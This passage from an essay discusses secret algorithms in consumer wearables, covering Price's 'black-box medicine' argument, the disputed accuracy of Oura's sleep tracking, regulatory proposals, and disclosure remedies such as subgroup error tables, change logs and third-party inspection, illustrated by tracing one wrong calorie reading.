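Some developers will not share the details of an algorithm, and others cannot. Price uses the term "black-box medicine" only for the second case, and gives duck recognition as an example. Most people can recognize a duck but could not write rules that would let a stranger do so reliably, and a program trained on 10,000 duck pictures can't supply those rules either. A large sleep model has the same problem. If engineers train it twice from different random starting values, they may get different weights that produce nearly the same results. Looking up those weights would not help a wearer understand last night's score.

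Researchers, however, would want to run the model more than read it. They could give it one night's recording, then the same recording with the pulse raised by five beats per minute, and see which sleep stages changed. This test would work even if nobody could interpret the model's weights. The argument also doesn't apply to short formulas such as Tanita's.

Price also points out that outsiders can judge an incomprehensible model by how its developers built it, how they validated it and what data they trained it on. Developers could disclose this information however complex the model is, but they often keep it secret too, to preserve a competitive advantage.

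### Updates and the lawsuit against Oura

A company that had to publish and retest every change might release fewer updates, including ones that correct errors. Price similarly argues that slow, expensive trials before sale suit products that stay the same, but that an algorithm can improve as it gathers data and a full approval process would delay those improvements.

This argument leaves out the question of accuracy, which is in dispute for Oura's sleep tracking. Android Authority's *Oura’s sleep tracking is under fire in a proposed class action lawsuit* (2026) reports on a complaint that some of the tracking has little more than a "coin flip's chance" of being right. The complaint cites a study in *Scientific Reports* in which the ring agreed with polysomnography on 53 percent of sleep-stage readings.

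Oura replies that random guessing among four stages would be right 25 percent of the time, not 50. That is correct, but a better comparison is a program that labels the entire night as light sleep. Adults spend about half the night in light sleep, so this program would be right about 50 percent of the time, and an accuracy of 53 percent would be a poor result. Oura also cites other studies, some independent, that found 70 to 79 percent agreement in healthy adults. Two human experts agree about 83 percent of the time.

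Some of Oura's objections to the study are strong. The researchers used only two ring sizes, and 14 of the 45 participants produced no usable data. They also compared five-minute blocks from the ring with 30-second laboratory readings. If a sleeper woke for one minute during a block that the ring labelled as light sleep, two of the ten laboratory readings in that block would count as errors. Oura makes its own 30-second readings available to researchers.

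Oura also objects that the study tested outdated software. The researchers collected their data in 2022, Oura released a major upgrade in 2023, and the paper, submitted in January 2025, does not report the algorithm version. This is a fair criticism, but careful studies often take two or three years, so a company that updates frequently could reject almost any study on these grounds. The same standard should apply to favourable results. Oura lists five validation studies in its defence, two of them dated 2021 and 2022. Readers need to know whether those two tested the upgraded algorithm before its release or an older one.

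An update can also lower the average error while making the product less accurate for some people. Suppose that 90 percent of customers have an error of 10 percent and the rest have an error of 15 percent. An update reduces the larger group's error to 7 percent but raises the smaller group's to 25 percent. The average error falls from 10.5 to 8.8 percent, so the company could honestly announce an improvement.

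Frequent updates are therefore a reason to publish version numbers and test results, and doing so would not stop a company from improving its software. Oura's own staff largely accept this. *Toward better evaluation of consumer sleep technologies*, a letter to a sleep journal by de Zambotti, Vallat and colleagues (2025), lists opaque proprietary algorithms and weaker performance in diverse groups among the barriers to clinical use. All but one of them work for Oura, and the company says the letter proposes reporting versions, among other measures.

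### Accuracy without explanation

Doctors use many treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. For decades surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would keep the disease from returning. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. Philosophers who put accuracy before explanation conclude that rejecting an accurate algorithm because it is opaque could lead to avoidable deaths.

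The comparison with aspirin is a good argument against requiring every algorithm to be simple, but a poor one for secrecy. Aspirin's makers did not know how it worked either, and anyone could analyse the tablets, whereas a watch company that keeps its formula secret is withholding something it knows. Drug companies also have to show their evidence. As Price notes, US drug labels summarize the important clinical studies, including any that found different effects in different groups of patients.

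Accuracy can substitute for explanation only if the accuracy tests are public, include the kinds of people who use the device, and apply to the version on sale. Philosophers who defend opaque medical algorithms similarly ask for tests on varied populations and continued checks after release. Few wellness metrics meet these conditions, and even Apple's published calorie errors are not broken down by body build.

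Readiness scores have no reference method to be checked against, so they can't meet these conditions in the usual way. In Undark's *Making Sense of Data From Wearable Health Trackers*, the physician Shree Nadkarni contrasts them with laboratory tests, which hospitals have to validate. Unless a trial shows that following a secret score helps people, its maker can't offer evidence that the score is accurate or explain how it is calculated.

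Opacity also matters more when nobody checks the output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor can compare an algorithm's answer with a patient's symptoms and other tests. A watch owner usually has only the number, although the stakes are lower when it is a calorie count.

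### Price's proposals

Price was writing about algorithms that might recommend an insulin dose or warn of a haemorrhage. He feared that FDA would either smother them with the full approval process or, in the case of phone apps, be too permissive. An app could do serious harm, for example, by suggesting hard exercise to someone with signs of heart trouble. His plan combines several kinds of oversight:

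- FDA would review algorithms before sale according to their risk, with strict review for those that guide surgery or chemotherapy and little more than registration for low-risk ones.
- FDA would monitor how they perform in real use. Price admits that such monitoring has a poor record, since it is often voluntary and the agency lacks the resources to enforce it.
- Developers would have to disclose how they built the algorithm, what data they used and, as far as they know, how it works. Hospitals, insurers and doctors could then judge it as well.
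- Independent experts would check the algorithm. Ford and Price (2016), in *Privacy and Accountability in Black-Box Medicine*, had already proposed independent gatekeepers to control what information passes between developers and those who verify their work, partly to protect patients' records.

Price recognizes that forced disclosure would weaken the incentive to develop algorithms. To limit the damage, the agency could delay publication, as patent offices do for 18 months, or let outsiders examine the information without using it to build a competing product. Governments could also offer grants or prizes, or pay for shared health databases so that each company does not have to collect all its own data. Price thinks the rules would probably need a new law, and should apply to future products, because forcing companies to reveal existing trade secrets might require the government to compensate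 them.

Under the plan, developers who disclose more get through review faster. Makers of wellness products have little reason to accept this, because they already sell without review. The plan also relies on hospitals and insurers as expert buyers, but most people choose a watch for themselves, so university laboratories and consumer organizations would have to check such products. One incentive might still work. In the University of Michigan's *More light needed on medical “shadow records” and “black box” tools*, Price suggests that openness about data and assumptions could make doctors more willing to use a tool and regulators less likely to crack down on it.

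### Remedies that leave the formula secret

None of the arguments for secrecy justifies hiding the calibration population or the test results. A company could publish both and still keep its constants secret.

| Remedy | Question it answers | Cost to the maker | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table describing the calibration population | Did the company measure people like me? | Very low if it kept records, though the table may reveal a narrow sample | Apple, for its sleep and hypertension features; Oura described its sleep training data |
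| Error by subgroup | For whom is the figure wrong, and by how much? | New tests if the groups are too small, and some bad publicity | Apple, for hypertension notifications; for calories, only wheelchair users have their own row |
| Dated change log | Did the software change when the readings did? | Low, since developers normally keep one internally | Partly: Oura gives researchers notice of major updates |
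| Raw-data access | What would another algorithm make of the same signal? | Battery life, storage and support; copying becomes easier | Apple and Fitbit, with limits |
| Confidential inspection by a third party | Which step causes the error? | Staff time, legal agreements and some risk of leaks | Some drug companies, for trial data; no known case for a calorie formula |

A change log would be more useful if each entry listed the figures the update affected and the results of running the old and new versions on the same recordings. Walch and Chee describe how developers of open-source sleep algorithms can attach release notes to each version and test it on public datasets. A company could do the same with a closed algorithm, as long as someone outside the company could verify the results. Freezing the software during a study, as Oura allows, would not show what an update had changed.

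*Navigating the Choice Between Wrist-Worn Research- and Consumer-Grade Wearables* (2026) explains that many consumer devices discard the raw signal, and that Apple and Fitbit devices provide some access if researchers set it up beforehand. A team that later finds a strange result may have no raw data to reanalyse. *Wearables as Translational Physiomarkers and Clinical Endpoints in Insomnia Research* (2025) calls for shared rules for processing raw signals, like those for scoring polysomnography, because laboratories process them differently and many use home-made tools.

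Companies could also agree on how to define the simpler measures. The World Sleep Society recommended in 2025 that all trackers report basic measures such as total sleep time and the time to fall asleep, and considers this compatible with proprietary methods. Shared definitions would make brands easier to compare but would not explain why a tracker's figure was wrong.

Confidential inspection is the least tested of these remedies for consumer products. Price's precedent comes from drug companies that let researchers examine clinical trial data if the researchers agree not to use the data to seek approval for a competing drug. Someone inspecting a watch's algorithm could sign a similar agreement and publish the findings without revealing the algorithm's constants. The inspector should be free to publish unfavourable results and should not depend on the company for future work. Ravanelli and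 colleagues point out that algorithms are often lost when a device reaches the end of its life, so depositing a working copy of each version would also help.

### Tracing one wrong calorie reading

Suppose a researcher finds the same error in 20 women similar to the one with 40 percent body fat, whose watch shows 6.4 calories a minute instead of 4.8. As before, either the formula uses weight in place of fat-free mass, or it correctly takes fat-free mass from a linked scale but the watch has misread a pulse of 120 as 140.

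A table of errors by subgroup would confirm that the watch reads a third too high for women like these and correctly for lean riders. It would not distinguish between the possible causes, because body fat can also weaken the light signal and make a misread pulse more likely. A change log could show whether the error began with an update, but if the software had not changed, both explanations would still be possible.

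The calibration table would be more revealing. If it listed four cyclists, each with 20 percent body fat, the researcher would have good reason to suspect the formula, though the watch might still have misread the pulse. A more varied group would not rule out a fault in the formula, which might still leave out body fat.

With the raw light signal, the researcher could calculate the pulse independently. A clear result of 120 would show that the sensor had worked, even if the company's software had counted 140 from the same signal.

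An inspector with access to the software could replace the watch's pulse reading with the chest strap's 120 and run the calculation again. If the result fell from 6.4 to 4.8, the watch's pulse reading caused the error. If it stayed at 6.4, the inspector could change only the fat-free mass. If the result still didn't change, that would mean the formula ignores fat-free mass. The inspector could report these findings without revealing any of the formula's constants.

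Of the five remedies, only inspection would identify the cause with confidence. If the formula was at fault, the calibration table would show whether the company already had the data to correct it.
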